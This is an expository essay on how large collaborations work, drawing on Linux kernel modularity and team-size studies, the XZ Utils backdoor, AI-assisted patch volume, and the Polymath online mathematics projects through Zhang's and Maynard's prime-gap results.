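| File | Screen | Messages | Contacts | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Itself | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Messages | – | Itself | Direct | Indirect |
| Contacts | – | – | Itself | Direct |
| Storage | – | – | – | Itself |

The *propagation cost* is the share of cells that contain an entry, counting each file as dependent on itself. Here it is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, so a change to one file can affect an average of two and a half of the four. In general, for n files,

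propagation cost = (number of direct, indirect and self-dependencies) / n²

Suppose a programmer now rearranges the code so that Screen, Messages and Contacts each use only Storage. There are still three direct dependencies, but no indirect ones, and the propagation cost falls to 7 out of 16, or about 44%. Whoever works on Contacts no longer has to worry about Messages or Screen. All three files still depend on Storage, so whoever changes it has to be careful.

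MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin compared 1998 versions of Linux and Mozilla, each with roughly 1,700 source files. Netscape's own programmers had written the Mozilla code, which the company had only just made public. The researchers measured each program's propagation cost, the share of its files that a change to an average file could reach. It was about 17% for Mozilla, or some 290 files, and about 5% for Linux, or about 85 files. Later that year Mozilla's developers redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell below 3%, lower than that of Linux.

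These figures measure how far a change could spread, but most changes don't spread that far. For example, a programmer who makes a function faster without altering its results affects nobody else's code. The method can also miss dependencies that involve no function call, as when two files assume that a date is written in the same format. It is still a better guide than asking developers whether their code is modular.

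### Does a modular design bring in contributors?

A modular design could help attract contributors, because a newcomer can do useful work after learning only one part of the program. Modularity also makes contributions easier to accept. In his 1999 essay *The Linux Edge*, Torvalds explained that without it he would have to check every file a patch changed, in case the patch affected something else. If somebody sent him a new filesystem, a way of organising data on a disk, he could accept it without fully trusting it, because it could not harm people who did not use it.

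The way a project is organised could also shape the structure of its code. Programmers at one company can sort out a tangled dependency by walking to the next desk, so they may let such dependencies accumulate, while people on different continents have good reason to keep their code separate. The *mirroring hypothesis* holds that products take on the structure of the organisations that make them. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin tested it in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* by comparing pairs of programs that did similar jobs, one from a scattered open-source community and the other from a more tightly run organisation. In every pair, the open-source program was more modular.

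That comparison cannot show whether modular design or a large group of contributors came first. Mozilla's redesign is more helpful because a fairly small group carried it out deliberately, within months, when the project still had few outside contributors. Mozilla therefore became modular through architects who were willing to rewrite the code, without needing many contributors. It is harder to say whether the new design then attracted more of them, since the browser was also becoming much more usable. A better test would be to follow many projects through similar redesigns and compare them with projects that kept their existing design.

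### Two opposite findings about team size

Brooks's warning about late projects is hard to test on open-source software, which often has no deadline. Researchers have instead studied whether each person gets more or less done as a team grows, and two groups reached opposite conclusions.

| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2014 | 2016 |
| Projects | 164 | 58 |
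| Measure of output | Number of commits | Amount of code changed |
| Who counts as the team | People who committed in the same few days | People who committed within about ten months |
| Output per person in larger teams | Higher | Lower |

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi found that output typically rose in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power 4/3. At that rate, doubling the developers multiplies output by about 2.5, so if ten people make 100 commits, twenty make about 250. The effect varied widely between projects and tended to be weaker in large groups. The researchers suggested that contributions prompt further ones, as when one person's new function gives others something to fix or extend.

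Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer examined more than 580,000 commits by over 30,000 developers. They objected to counting commits, which vary enormously in size, and instead measured how many characters each one changed. They also linked developers who had edited the same files. As teams grew, output per person fell further in projects where these links multiplied faster, as one would expect from Brooks's argument about communication.

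The choice of time window may explain much of the disagreement. In a project with 50 regular contributors, five might make one commit each in a quiet week, and twenty might make three each in the week before a release. Four times as many people are active and they make twelve times as many commits, so output seems to rise much faster than team size. But the team had 50 members in both weeks, and the increase came from the deadline. Scholtes and colleagues avoid this problem by counting people over ten months, though they also count people who sent one patch and left. Their method is better for deciding how many people a project should have. Sornette and colleagues may have measured bursts of activity more than the effect of team size.

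The kernel's figures look more like those of Scholtes and colleagues. The earliest count below comes from *Where 2.6.25 came from* (Corbet, 2008), written shortly before that version was finished. The count for 6.16 comes from *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025). *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives LWN's figures for the latest release.

| Version | Date | Commits | Developers | First-time developers | Commits per developer |
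|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.25 | April 2008 | 12,269 | 1,174 | – | 10.5 |
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 | 7.1 |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 | 6.7 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 | 6.0 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 | 6.2 |

Between 2008 and October 2026 the number of developers grew about 2.6 times and the number of commits about 1.5 times, so commits per developer fell. That can happen without newcomers slowing the others down. If 100 people make ten commits each and another 100 arrive and make one each, output rises from 1,000 to 1,100 commits while the average falls from 10 to 5.5. Brooks's law would hold only if the newcomers took up so much of the others' time that the whole project slowed down.

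New contributors take up some of maintainers' time. Corbet tracked 5,424 people who first contributed to the Linux kernel between early 2019 and mid-2022, and found that 36% contributed to only one release. A maintainer who taught one of them how to prepare a patch got little in return. But just under 20% were still contributing in 2025, and some of those will presumably become maintainers.

### Could the kernel do without Torvalds?

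Linux went without its integrator for a few weeks in 2018, so we can see how the project ran in his absence. Historians have no such evidence for Los Alamos without Oppenheimer. In September, Torvalds apologised for years of abusive emails to other developers and took a break to work on his behaviour. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who was already in charge of fixes to released kernels, took over. He published version 4.19 on 22 October, a normal interval of about ten weeks after the previous version, and then handed the repository back to Torvalds.

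The project had no trouble with Torvalds's absence, but it came at an easy time. He had already merged the new features for Linux 4.19 in August and published four test versions. Kroah-Hartman had to judge fixes and decide when the kernel was ready. He did not have to handle a merge window, in which the integrator decides on thousands of new commits in two weeks, or settle a long dispute between maintainers who knew Torvalds would not return.

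Torvalds has not yet tested whether somebody else can run a merge window. In October 2026 he opened the one for Linux 7.4 just as he was leaving on a family holiday, and warned that he might need an extra week. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that he finished on the usual schedule, even though it was the largest merge window on record. This shows only that he can do the job while travelling.

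In January 2026 the Linux kernel's developers added a plan for replacing Linus Torvalds to its documentation. If the people in charge of the main repository can no longer do the work or arrange a handover, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior developers, has 72 hours to start a discussion among those who attended. They meet with the technical board that advises the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports the project, and have two weeks to tell everyone else the next steps. The plan specifies who will choose a successor and allows them to choose more than one person, but it does not name anyone.

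If Torvalds left, the kernel project would keep its files and history, because anyone can copy the repository. It would also keep much of what he knows about the code, because each subsystem's maintainers know it better than he does. A successor would find it harder to inherit his authority to refuse work from senior colleagues. Apache avoided depending on one person for this by having its core developers vote on disputed changes and take turns as the release manager, who decided when the software was ready. But only 12 people had a vote for most of the period that Mockus and colleagues studied, and a vote among thousands of kernel developers would be much slower.

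### Too much to review

A project can also depend heavily on a maintainer few people have heard of. Many versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained almost alone. In 2022 several accounts complained on its mailing list that he was too slow and urged him to let somebody else help. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Somebody using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since late 2021 and gradually became a co-maintainer.

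In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions of the compression software XZ Utils that contained a backdoor. On some systems it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few versions that ordinary users relied on.

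The code was open, and Freund's discovery is the kind Raymond had in mind. But Raymond's argument depends on people looking at the code, and hardly anyone was looking at XZ. Jia Tan had also hidden the backdoor in what appeared to be test data, and put the instructions that activated it in the release files but not in the public repository, so even someone who read every patch could have missed it. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning enough trust for Collin to share the reviewing, which suggests how valuable that trust was.

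AI tools have since made patches and bug reports much easier to write. At first many of the reports were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports he received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, but he and his colleagues had to investigate each one.

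The kernel's problem in 2026 is different, because many of the AI-assisted patches are correct. In August, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*, Torvalds attributed an unusually large number of late fixes to AI review tools and called it a "new normal". The merge window for 7.4 brought in 19,671 commits, compared with the roughly 15,000 he considers usual. He attributes the increase mainly to AI tools, though he says developers often rewrite the patches the tools suggest. Nobody knows exactly what share of commits involved AI, because contributors do not always disclose its use. Only 31 commits in version 7.0 were tagged as AI-assisted, and Corbet thinks many people leave the tag out.

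Maintainers have to spend time on patches even when they are correct. Vaughan-Nichols reports that, during work on 7.3, Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches merged for the next release seemed to be "AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications". Kicinski wrote that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed" and warned that the several AI models they were using to help with reviews "can only do so much". He had already been trying to get people to review more. His regular statistics, *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (2026), give each participant a score that is roughly the number of patches they reviewed minus the number they posted, so someone who posts 50 patches and reviews ten ends up well below zero.

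In terms of Amdahl's law, AI tools have sped up the writing of patches, which people could already do in parallel, more than the step where a few trusted people decide what to accept. That step has not yet stopped the kernel from growing. Version 7.3 came out on schedule with 32% more commits than 7.0 had six months earlier. Its maintainers must have found more time, got useful help from AI reviewers, or looked at each patch less closely. The available review tags don't show which, because they predate most of the surge. Reviewers had tagged 56% of the commits in 6.19 and 54% of those in 7.0.

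## Polymath1 and the open online mathematics projects

Linux developers can work in parallel because the kernel's design mostly keeps one driver from interfering with another. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, wanted to know whether a large group could also solve a problem that nobody knows how to divide. In January 2009 he asked this on his blog. He had in mind a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", unlike the search for large primes, in which thousands of home computers each test different numbers. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whose essay on doing science online had prompted the post, quotes much of it in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*

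### Gowers's reasons and rules

Gowers argued that solving a problem can take a lucky idea, and that a large group is more likely to include somebody who has it. Groves had used similar reasoning when he built several uranium plants.

People also know different things, so a mathematician may spend weeks on a small conjecture that a colleague could have dismissed in a minute. They differ in temperament too. Some enjoy proposing ideas, while others prefer to criticise them, work out the details or organise muddled ideas into a coherent picture. A large group would let them specialise. None of this requires dividing the problem, because everybody can think about the whole of it.

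The plan depended on people sharing their thoughts early. Gowers asked for short comments, even if their ideas were undeveloped or probably wrong, and told contributors not to go away for two weeks to work something out. He hoped that a big idea would emerge from a series of small ones without anybody having to think very hard. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, notes that Gowers even discouraged calculating on paper, though people did not follow this strictly. If the group agreed that somebody should do technical work alone, that person would ideally return with a short statement that others could use without understanding its proof.

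Contributors would publish under a shared pseudonym, but the blog would show who said what. Gowers thought this would reverse the usual incentive to keep a good idea secret, because anyone who held one back might see someone else post it first.

### Tic-tac-toe in many dimensions

For the first project, Polymath1, Gowers chose the *density Hales-Jewett theorem*. It concerns a kind of tic-tac-toe in which you fill as many cells as you can without completing a line. Here is one way to fill six cells of an ordinary board:

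| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | – | X | X |
| Row 2 | X | X | – |
| Row 3 | X | – | X |

Every row and column has a gap, and so does the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other diagonal is full, but it is not a line in the theorem's sense. Each cell's label is its row number followed by its column number. A line comes from a pattern with one or more wildcards, written x, which all take the value 1, then 2, then 3. The pattern 2x gives 21, 22 and 23, the second row, and xx gives 11, 22 and 33, the diagonal that counts as a line. The other diagonal is 13, 22 and 31, and no pattern produces it because one number rises as the other falls.

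You can fill at most six of the nine cells, or 67%, because a seventh X would complete a row. On a four-dimensional board you can fill 52 of 81 cells, or 64%, and on a six-dimensional board 450 of 729, or 62%. By the theorem, this share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. Even if you fill only 1% of the cells, you cannot avoid a line once the board has enough dimensions. The same is true if each side of the board is longer than three cells.

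Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved the theorem in 1991 using ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof for boards with sides of three, or an explanation of why the approach he had in mind would not work. Unlike people working on an open conjecture, the participants therefore knew from the start that the theorem was true.

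### Thirty-seven days and a slow write-up

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February 2009 with 38 observations. In the next 24 hours, six people (a high-school teacher, a graduate student and four professors) posted 24 comments. Nielsen's *update on the polymath project* counts nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments from about 14 people in the first week.

Four days after the start, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, began a second discussion on his own blog to work out exactly how many cells you can fill on small boards. The figures above come from that discussion. The project had split in two after all, though nobody had planned it.

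On 10 March, Gowers announced that he was confident the group had a proof. The proof covered boards with sides of any length and used a different approach from the one he had proposed. By then, according to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”*, 27 people had written roughly 800 mathematical comments containing 170,000 words in 37 days.

Public criticism may explain some of the speed. In Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers says that mathematicians can spend weeks or months on a line of reasoning that another expert would immediately see is hopeless. He suggests that showing every attempt to other people makes the process much faster.

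Turning the comments into a paper took until October, because the argument was scattered across hundreds of them. A blog orders comments by time rather than subject, and Barany found that participants constantly had to write summaries to keep track. Each participant could write a comment once for everybody, while Brooks's programmers needed separate conversations with one another, but everyone then had to read that comment. The comments totaled 170,000 words, or about 4,600 a day, and twice as many people writing at the same rate would have doubled each participant's reading.

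### How many people did it take?

Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but wrote that the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, finds 23 people with notable contributions. Two later academic studies give larger figures: Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, and Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*. The counts differ mainly because they measure different things:

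| People | Source | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Scientific American | Those who did most of the work |
| 23 | Nielsen | Those with a notable mathematical contribution on the project's timeline after seven weeks |
| 27 | Nielsen | Those who had written mathematical comments by 10 March |
| Fewer than 50 | Pease and colleagues | Active participants |
| 118 | Gargiulo and colleagues | Everyone who posted between February and July 2009 |

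Polymath1 was very large for a pure mathematics project, but small compared with Linux or even the Newmanry. Most people in the widest count of participants wrote very little. Gargiulo and colleagues found that the most active tenth of users, about 12 people, wrote roughly 80% of the posts.

### Leaders and occasional contributors

The number of comments a person wrote is a poor guide to their influence. In *The Polymath Project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) tried to measure influence in Polymath1. They counted a comment as important if it appeared on the project's official timeline, contributed to a comment that did, prompted many others, or usefully linked other contributions. A small share of users wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something highly influential. Some people wrote only a few comments, all of them very important. Seniority, estimated from citations,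 did not predict how much people contributed or how important their contributions were.

Cranshaw and Kittur also found that leadership mattered. Gowers, Tao and perhaps a third person did the work of integrators: they summarised progress, judged which earlier ideas were relevant and suggested where to go next. They also contributed heavily to the proof. The two discussions on Gowers's and Tao's blogs ran well in parallel, but attempts to split the work within either one mostly failed, except for a reading group that Tao set up to study background papers. This suggests Gowers was right that people could help with his problem but could not easily take separate pieces of it.

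The number of replies can overstate a comment's importance, since people may reply because Tao wrote it or because it is confusing. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, tested whether a computer could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. It did better using the comments themselves than using the reactions to them. At best, it did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, and the task was hard for both. If people cannot easily recognise a breakthrough, a group needs somebody who understands the whole discussion well enough to notice one.

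Kloumann and colleagues also compared the research projects with *mini-polymaths*, in which Tao invited readers to solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the research projects, fewer people wrote a much larger share of the comments. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) reports that in July 2011 readers solved one of the Olympiad problems in less than two hours, with 147 comments.

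One likely reason is that an Olympiad problem needs little background, so anyone can start thinking about it right away. A research discussion becomes harder to join each day, and Cranshaw and Kittur found that Polymath1's core members had started very early. The projects' lengths may matter too, because two hours is too short for one person to write hundreds of comments.

Gargiulo and colleagues found that when twice as many people were active in five research projects, they typically wrote about 2.75 times as many posts. Sornette's group found a similar pattern in open-source software, and in both cases the cause may be bursts of activity more than group size. In the mathematics projects, these bursts may have formed around a promising idea. The number of posts also doesn't measure how much mathematics was proved.

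The study also looked for posts that changed the course of a discussion. It scored a post highly if its mathematical terms differed from those in recent posts but resembled those in later ones. In Polymath1, the most active users wrote more of these posts than their share of all posts would predict. The same was true of the least active users in Polymath5, a project on a problem of Paul Erdős. The score cannot distinguish a breakthrough from a dead end that participants pursued at length, but the results are consistent with Cranshaw and Kittur's conclusion that occasional contributors can matter.

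### The projects that stalled

The Polymath wiki lists 16 numbered projects, which began between 2009 and 2018. Most did not reach their original goal. Gargiulo and colleagues count six that led to a peer-reviewed paper, but not all of those six solved their original problem.

Polymath4, for example, aimed to find a method of producing large prime numbers that used no randomness and was guaranteed to be fast. Cryptography uses such primes, and a computer can find one by testing random numbers until one is prime. This usually takes little time, because roughly one in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime, but the time depends on chance. The best method without randomness known at the time took about √N steps to find a prime near N, or some 10⁵⁰ steps for a 100-digit number.

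The group found a faster way to tell whether a range of numbers contains an odd or an even number of primes. An odd count means the range contains at least one prime, but an even count could be zero. The group published this partial result but not the fast method it had set out to find.

Other projects achieved less. Polymath11, for example, spent a year on Frankl's conjecture and stopped in January 2017 without a proof. The conjecture states that in any finite collection of sets where the union of any two sets is also in the collection, at least one element belongs to half or more of the sets.

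In *Strength in numbers*, Ball (2014) quotes Tao as saying that projects needing "a genuinely new idea" had "so far not been terribly successful". Tao thought the format worked best when a problem interested many mathematicians and could be split into independent parts, many of which were within reach of known techniques. This is nearly the opposite of what Gowers had set out to test. The project on gaps between prime numbers, which began in 2013, fitted Tao's description much better.

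Pease and colleagues defend the format, writing that the unsuccessful projects failed because they did not find a mathematical breakthrough. They have a point, since most of these problems had defeated individual experts and may have been too hard. But one of Gowers's main reasons for gathering a crowd was that it would be more likely to have the lucky idea. The record on famous problems gives this little support, perhaps because people's chances of having the idea are not independent. Tao told Scientific American that experts already know the dead ends of a famous conjecture, and people who have read the same papers may all get stuck in the same place.

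### The Erdős discrepancy problem

Polymath5 also stalled, but its partial result later became part of a solution. The project worked on a question Erdős asked in the 1930s about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. For a step size of 3, one adds up the 3rd, 6th, 9th and later terms and tracks how far the running total gets from zero. Erdős asked whether some sequence keeps that distance within a single fixed limit for every step size.

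Alternating +1 and −1 does not keep the total within a fixed limit for every step size. With a step size of 1 the total stays between 0 and 1, but with a step size of 2 you pick only −1s, and the total falls forever. Erdős conjectured that in every sequence of +1s and −1s, for any limit, some step size takes the total further from zero than that limit. For a limit of 1, this happens by the 12th term of every sequence. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to show that for a limit of 2, it happens by the 1,161st. But no search of this kind could cover every possible limit.

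In Polymath5, 107 people wrote 2,586 posts between December 2009 and September 2012. They showed that it was enough to study *multiplicative* sequences, in which the term at position a × b is always the product of the terms at a and b. Call the term at position j f(j). Adding the first n terms with step size d then gives

f(d) + f(2d) + … + f(nd) = f(d) × (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n))

Since f(d) is either +1 or −1, the total is the same distance from zero as it would be with a step size of 1, so no other step size has to be considered. The full reduction allows the terms to be complex numbers of size 1, chooses the sequence at random and limits the totals only on average.

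The remaining problem was hard because the total can grow very slowly. In one multiplicative sequence, a position gets +1 if dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and −1 if it leaves a remainder of 2. A multiple of 3 gets the same value as the number left after dividing out all its factors of 3. This sequence's total first reaches 3 at the 13th term and 10 at the 29,524th. Polymath5 had no way to prove that the total of every multiplicative sequence of +1s and −1s eventually passes any limit, and activity had stopped by the end of 2012.

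The missing technique came from outside the project. In 2015 Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł found a new way to study multiplicative functions over short ranges of numbers, and Tao worked with them to extend it. That September, a reader named Uwe Stroinski commented on Tao's blog that this work might be connected to the Erdős discrepancy problem. Tao at first thought the resemblance was superficial, but then realised that a conjecture related to the new work would solve the problem. He found that a weaker version of the conjecture was enough, proved that version, and posted his solution to the problem later that month.

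Breakthrough Prize's *Can math be crowdsourced?* (2016) says that the online project broke down an eighty-year-old problem and Tao then solved it. This leaves out Matomäki and Radziwiłł, without whose technique the reduction might have sat unused for much longer. Extra participants in 2012 would first have had to discover something similar. The summary also leaves out Stroinski, who suggested combining the reduction with the technique. Tao had taken part in Polymath5 and knew the technique well, but he needed somebody else to make the connection. Gowers had hoped for this kind of luck, although it came nearly three years after the project had gone quiet.

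### Activity since 2018

The last numbered project on the Polymath wiki began in April 2018, and the original format is largely dormant in 2026. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Aniket Kittur calls Polymath1 "a bit of a perfect storm" that came when people were trying out new ways to work together online.

CrowdMath, a version for students, has lasted longer. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the education company Art of Problem Solving started it in 2016, and it gives high-school and undergraduate students unsolved problems that mentors think are within their reach. Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdMath*, traced 164 results from its forum. Students completed 59 of them in 2017 but only seven in 2025. The longest chain of contributing posts had 25, but for 81 results the researchers found only one post that contributed to the proof. This suggests that one person often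 did the work and then announced it, though students may also have used earlier discussion that the researchers did not link to the result.

Other mathematicians now work together on a list of problems instead of a single one. Thomas Bloom's website indexes the problems Erdős posed, and it has led to many online collaborations. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, but some of these had solutions in the literature that nobody had found. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, report using the AI model to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Gowers had wanted a large group partly so that someone in it would know of such solutions. Some mathematicians also divide proofs into pieces that a computer can check.

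## Polymath8 and the gaps between prime numbers

Polymath8 began in June 2013 with a problem that people could split into nearly independent parts, an advantage that most of the other online projects lacked. It also started from a newly proved theorem, so participants could improve a known argument instead of finding one. *The "Bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects the accounts of ten people who took part in the project or followed it.

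### Zhang's theorem

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Among numbers with more than about 30 million digits, the average gap between primes is more than 70 million. Mathematicians nevertheless believe that there are infinitely many pairs of primes only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13. This is the *twin prime conjecture*. Until 2013 nobody had proved the same thing for any fixed distance, however large. That May, Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000.

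Sliding a strip of card with holes in it along a row of the whole numbers helps show how the proof works. If the holes are at positions 0, 2 and 4 and the card starts at 3, they show the primes 3, 5 and 7. No later position shows three primes, because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. With holes at 0, 2 and 6, the card shows the primes 5, 7 and 11, then 11, 13 and 17, then 17, 19 and 23.

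Dividing 0, 2 and 4 by 3 leaves remainders of 0, 2 and 1. These are all the possible remainders, so wherever you start the card, some hole lands on a multiple of 3. Dividing 0, 2 and 6 by 3 leaves only 0 and 2, so some starting points avoid the multiples of 3. An *admissible tuple* is a set of positions, such as (0, 2, 6) but not (0, 2, 4), that misses at least one remainder for every prime.

Nobody has proved that the holes at 0, 2 and 6 show three primes infinitely often. Zhang proved a weaker result about much bigger cards. If a card has 3,500,000 holes in an admissible pattern, infinitely often at least two of the holes show primes. Those two primes are no further apart than the card is wide, and Zhang had a card less than 70 million wide.

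### From remainders to a gap

The argument uses three quantities. Theta (θ) measures how evenly mathematicians can prove that primes fall among the possible remainders, k is the number of holes the card needs, and H is the width of the card and therefore the bound on the gap.

Apart from 2 and 5, every prime leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 7 or 9 when divided by 10 (its last digit), and about a quarter of primes leave each. Primes should be spread just as evenly among the possible remainders for other divisors, but this is harder to prove when the divisor is large compared with the primes. For primes around size X, a result with a given θ covers most divisors up to X^θ. A classic theorem by Bombieri and Vinogradov reaches θ = ½, which for primes with 1,168 digits means divisors of up to about 584 digits.

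Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım found the link between θ and k in 2005. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, explains that they favoured starting points where the numbers in the holes have few prime factors, then calculated how many primes the holes show on average. The answer is about

2θ / (1 + 1/√k)²

If this average is above 1, some starting point must show at least two primes. When θ is exactly ½, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is more than 1, so no number of holes is enough, but when θ is even slightly larger, a card with enough holes will work.

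Zhang reached θ = ½ + 1/1168 for divisors with no large prime factors. In the example above, that is one extra digit. At that value of θ, the formula requires about 1.4 million holes. Zhang's own argument required more, and he wrote that he was not trying to find the smallest possible gap.

The final step, from k to H, is a search for the narrowest admissible card with k holes. Polymath8's wiki page *Bounded gaps between primes* gives H as roughly k times the natural logarithm of k.

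Much of what Zhang needed was already in print. In the 1980s Bombieri, Fouvry, Friedlander and Iwaniec had gone beyond θ = ½, but only under technical restrictions that kept anyone from using their results in the 2005 method. Zhang modified both the results and the method so that they fitted together. Motohashi and Pintz had already published an equivalent change to the method. The founding idea was therefore partly a combination of existing work, though Zhang still had to complete a very difficult proof to make it succeed.

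### The production line

People began lowering Zhang's bound within weeks. One mathematician lowered it to 63,374,611 by replacing a single crude estimate. On 30 May, Scott Morrison wrote a blog post in which he used a computer to get 59,470,640. These first improvements required only the first two pages of Zhang's paper. Tao planned to spend a few minutes on the problem, found that ten minutes' work could earn him a brief "world record", and ended up shelving a long research project of his own.

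梦晨 (2026), in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, reports Tao's later recollection that the race was tempting authors to cut corners in explaining and checking their work. On 4 June he proposed a Polymath project to turn the competition into a collaboration. By mid-June it had five loosely connected groups:

| Group | Task | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Types I and II | Improve two of the three kinds of estimate in Zhang's proof | Stronger estimates |
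| Type III | Improve the third kind, which used more exotic mathematics | Stronger estimates |
| Combinatorics | Combine the three kinds of estimate | A larger θ |
| Sieve | Work out how many holes the card needs | A smaller k |
| Tuples | Find the narrowest card with that many holes | A smaller H |

Tao compared this to a "factory production line". When someone improved a Type I estimate, the combinatorics group worked out the effect on θ, the sieve group used that to get a new k, and the tuples group then found a new H. The bound fell almost daily for several weeks.

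Although the work was sequential in Thompson's terms, all the groups could start at once because Zhang had already supplied a working version of every step. Someone searching for narrower cards with 3,500,000 holes could lower H without knowing whether k was about to change. The rounds of a bomb calculation at Los Alamos, by contrast, had to run in order.

The groups had to pass each other only a few numbers because each step was a theorem of the form "if you can prove this much about θ, then this k is large enough". The next group needed the number but not the proof behind it. Gowers had hoped that people would share technical work in this way. The participants soon automated much of the process. They kept an online database of the narrowest known cards with up to 5,000 holes and used a few lines of code to turn a better estimate into a new k.

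People could therefore contribute without learning the whole subject. Andrew Sutherland, a researcher at MIT, considered Zhang's techniques well outside his main area, but he noticed that the search for narrow tuples was "essentially self-contained" and suited algorithms he knew. Wouter Castryck joined the same group and was a little disappointed when other participants made k so small that the group's methods were no longer needed.

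Progress on one step sometimes created work on another. When k fell to about 6,000, one error became too large for the sieve group to keep ignoring. János Pintz, who had been following the project from outside, found a more efficient way to handle it, and k dropped to about 5,000 almost immediately.

The main milestones in 2013 were:

| When | What changed | k | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Zhang's proof | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
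| 30 May | Morrison's narrower card | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| Early June | First savings in k | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| June | A better formula in the sieve | 34,429 | About 390,000 |
| June | Pintz's improvements to Zhang's constants | 26,024 | About 280,000 |
| End of June | Improvements by all the groups | Below 1,000 | Below 7,000 |
| Summer | Better Type I estimates | 632 | 4,680 |

Tao puts the number of active participants at "perhaps a dozen or two". The participants benefited from having an audience. After they worked out the better sieve formula, a reader pointed out that other mathematicians had already found it. Philippe Michel and three colleagues had a simpler and stronger way to do the Type III estimates. Michel thinks that without Polymath8 they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement, and would most likely have forgotten it.

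### Writing and checking 163 pages

Participants wrote different sections of the paper in parallel, using a shared folder. The first full version was 163 pages, about three times as long as Zhang's paper, and its length surprised Tao. He observed that nobody had needed to absorb the whole argument during the research.

Dividing the work had let people postpone reading the whole argument, but somebody still had to check that the pieces formed a correct proof. Emmanuel Kowalski, one of Michel's three colleagues, felt he had to read everything because the paper would list him as a participant. He went through the text line by line and recalculated every numerical constant. He found only one minor mathematical mistake, and the referees found a few more.

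Kowalski thought the number of errors was exceptionally small. He warned that a similar paper "without a strong guiding hand like Tao's" could have serious problems if its authors worked separately and none of them fully mastered every part. Castryck admitted that he had not grasped every detail. He found this "somewhat uncomfortable" for a co-author, but thought it might be unavoidable on a production line.

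Tao was both architect and integrator. He wrote blog posts explaining Zhang's proof and hosted most of the discussion, although the search for narrow tuples stayed on Morrison's blog. Early on, he worked mostly on the sieve. Sutherland lists four features that made the problem suitable: it was famous, progress was easy to measure, it split naturally into "more or less independent" parts, and it had a leader "who could see the whole picture". He says these features together were enough for success, but does not claim that every such project needs them all.

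These judgments of Tao, like most of the praise for Oppenheimer, come from people who had just succeeded under the leader they were praising. Polymath8's public record of Tao's posts and everyone's replies does show that he did much of the organising, but it cannot show whether someone else could have done it equally well. Zhang also deserves some of the credit for the architecture, because the groups largely followed the structure of his proof.

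### Maynard's shortcut

James Maynard, who had been working on closely related problems as a graduate student, read several of the project's posts but did not take part. He tried to avoid working on anything too close to it because he did not want to compete. When he returned to ideas he had had several months earlier about changing the 2005 method, he saw how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped him. In late October 2013, while the Polymath participants were proofreading their paper, he announced a bound of 700, which he soon lowered to 600.

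Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had chosen their starting points by multiplying the numbers in the holes and looking at the divisors of the product. Maynard looked at the divisors of each number separately. This gave him far more freedom to favour starting points likely to show primes, and he could get the average above 1 even when θ was only ½, so he no longer needed to go beyond the theorem of Bombieri and Vinogradov.

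Three of the five Polymath groups had been working to increase θ. Tao calls the estimates needed for this the most difficult and novel part of both Zhang's work and the project's, but Maynard got a much better bound without them. His method also showed, as Zhang's had not, that three, four or any other number of primes occur within some fixed distance of one another infinitely often.

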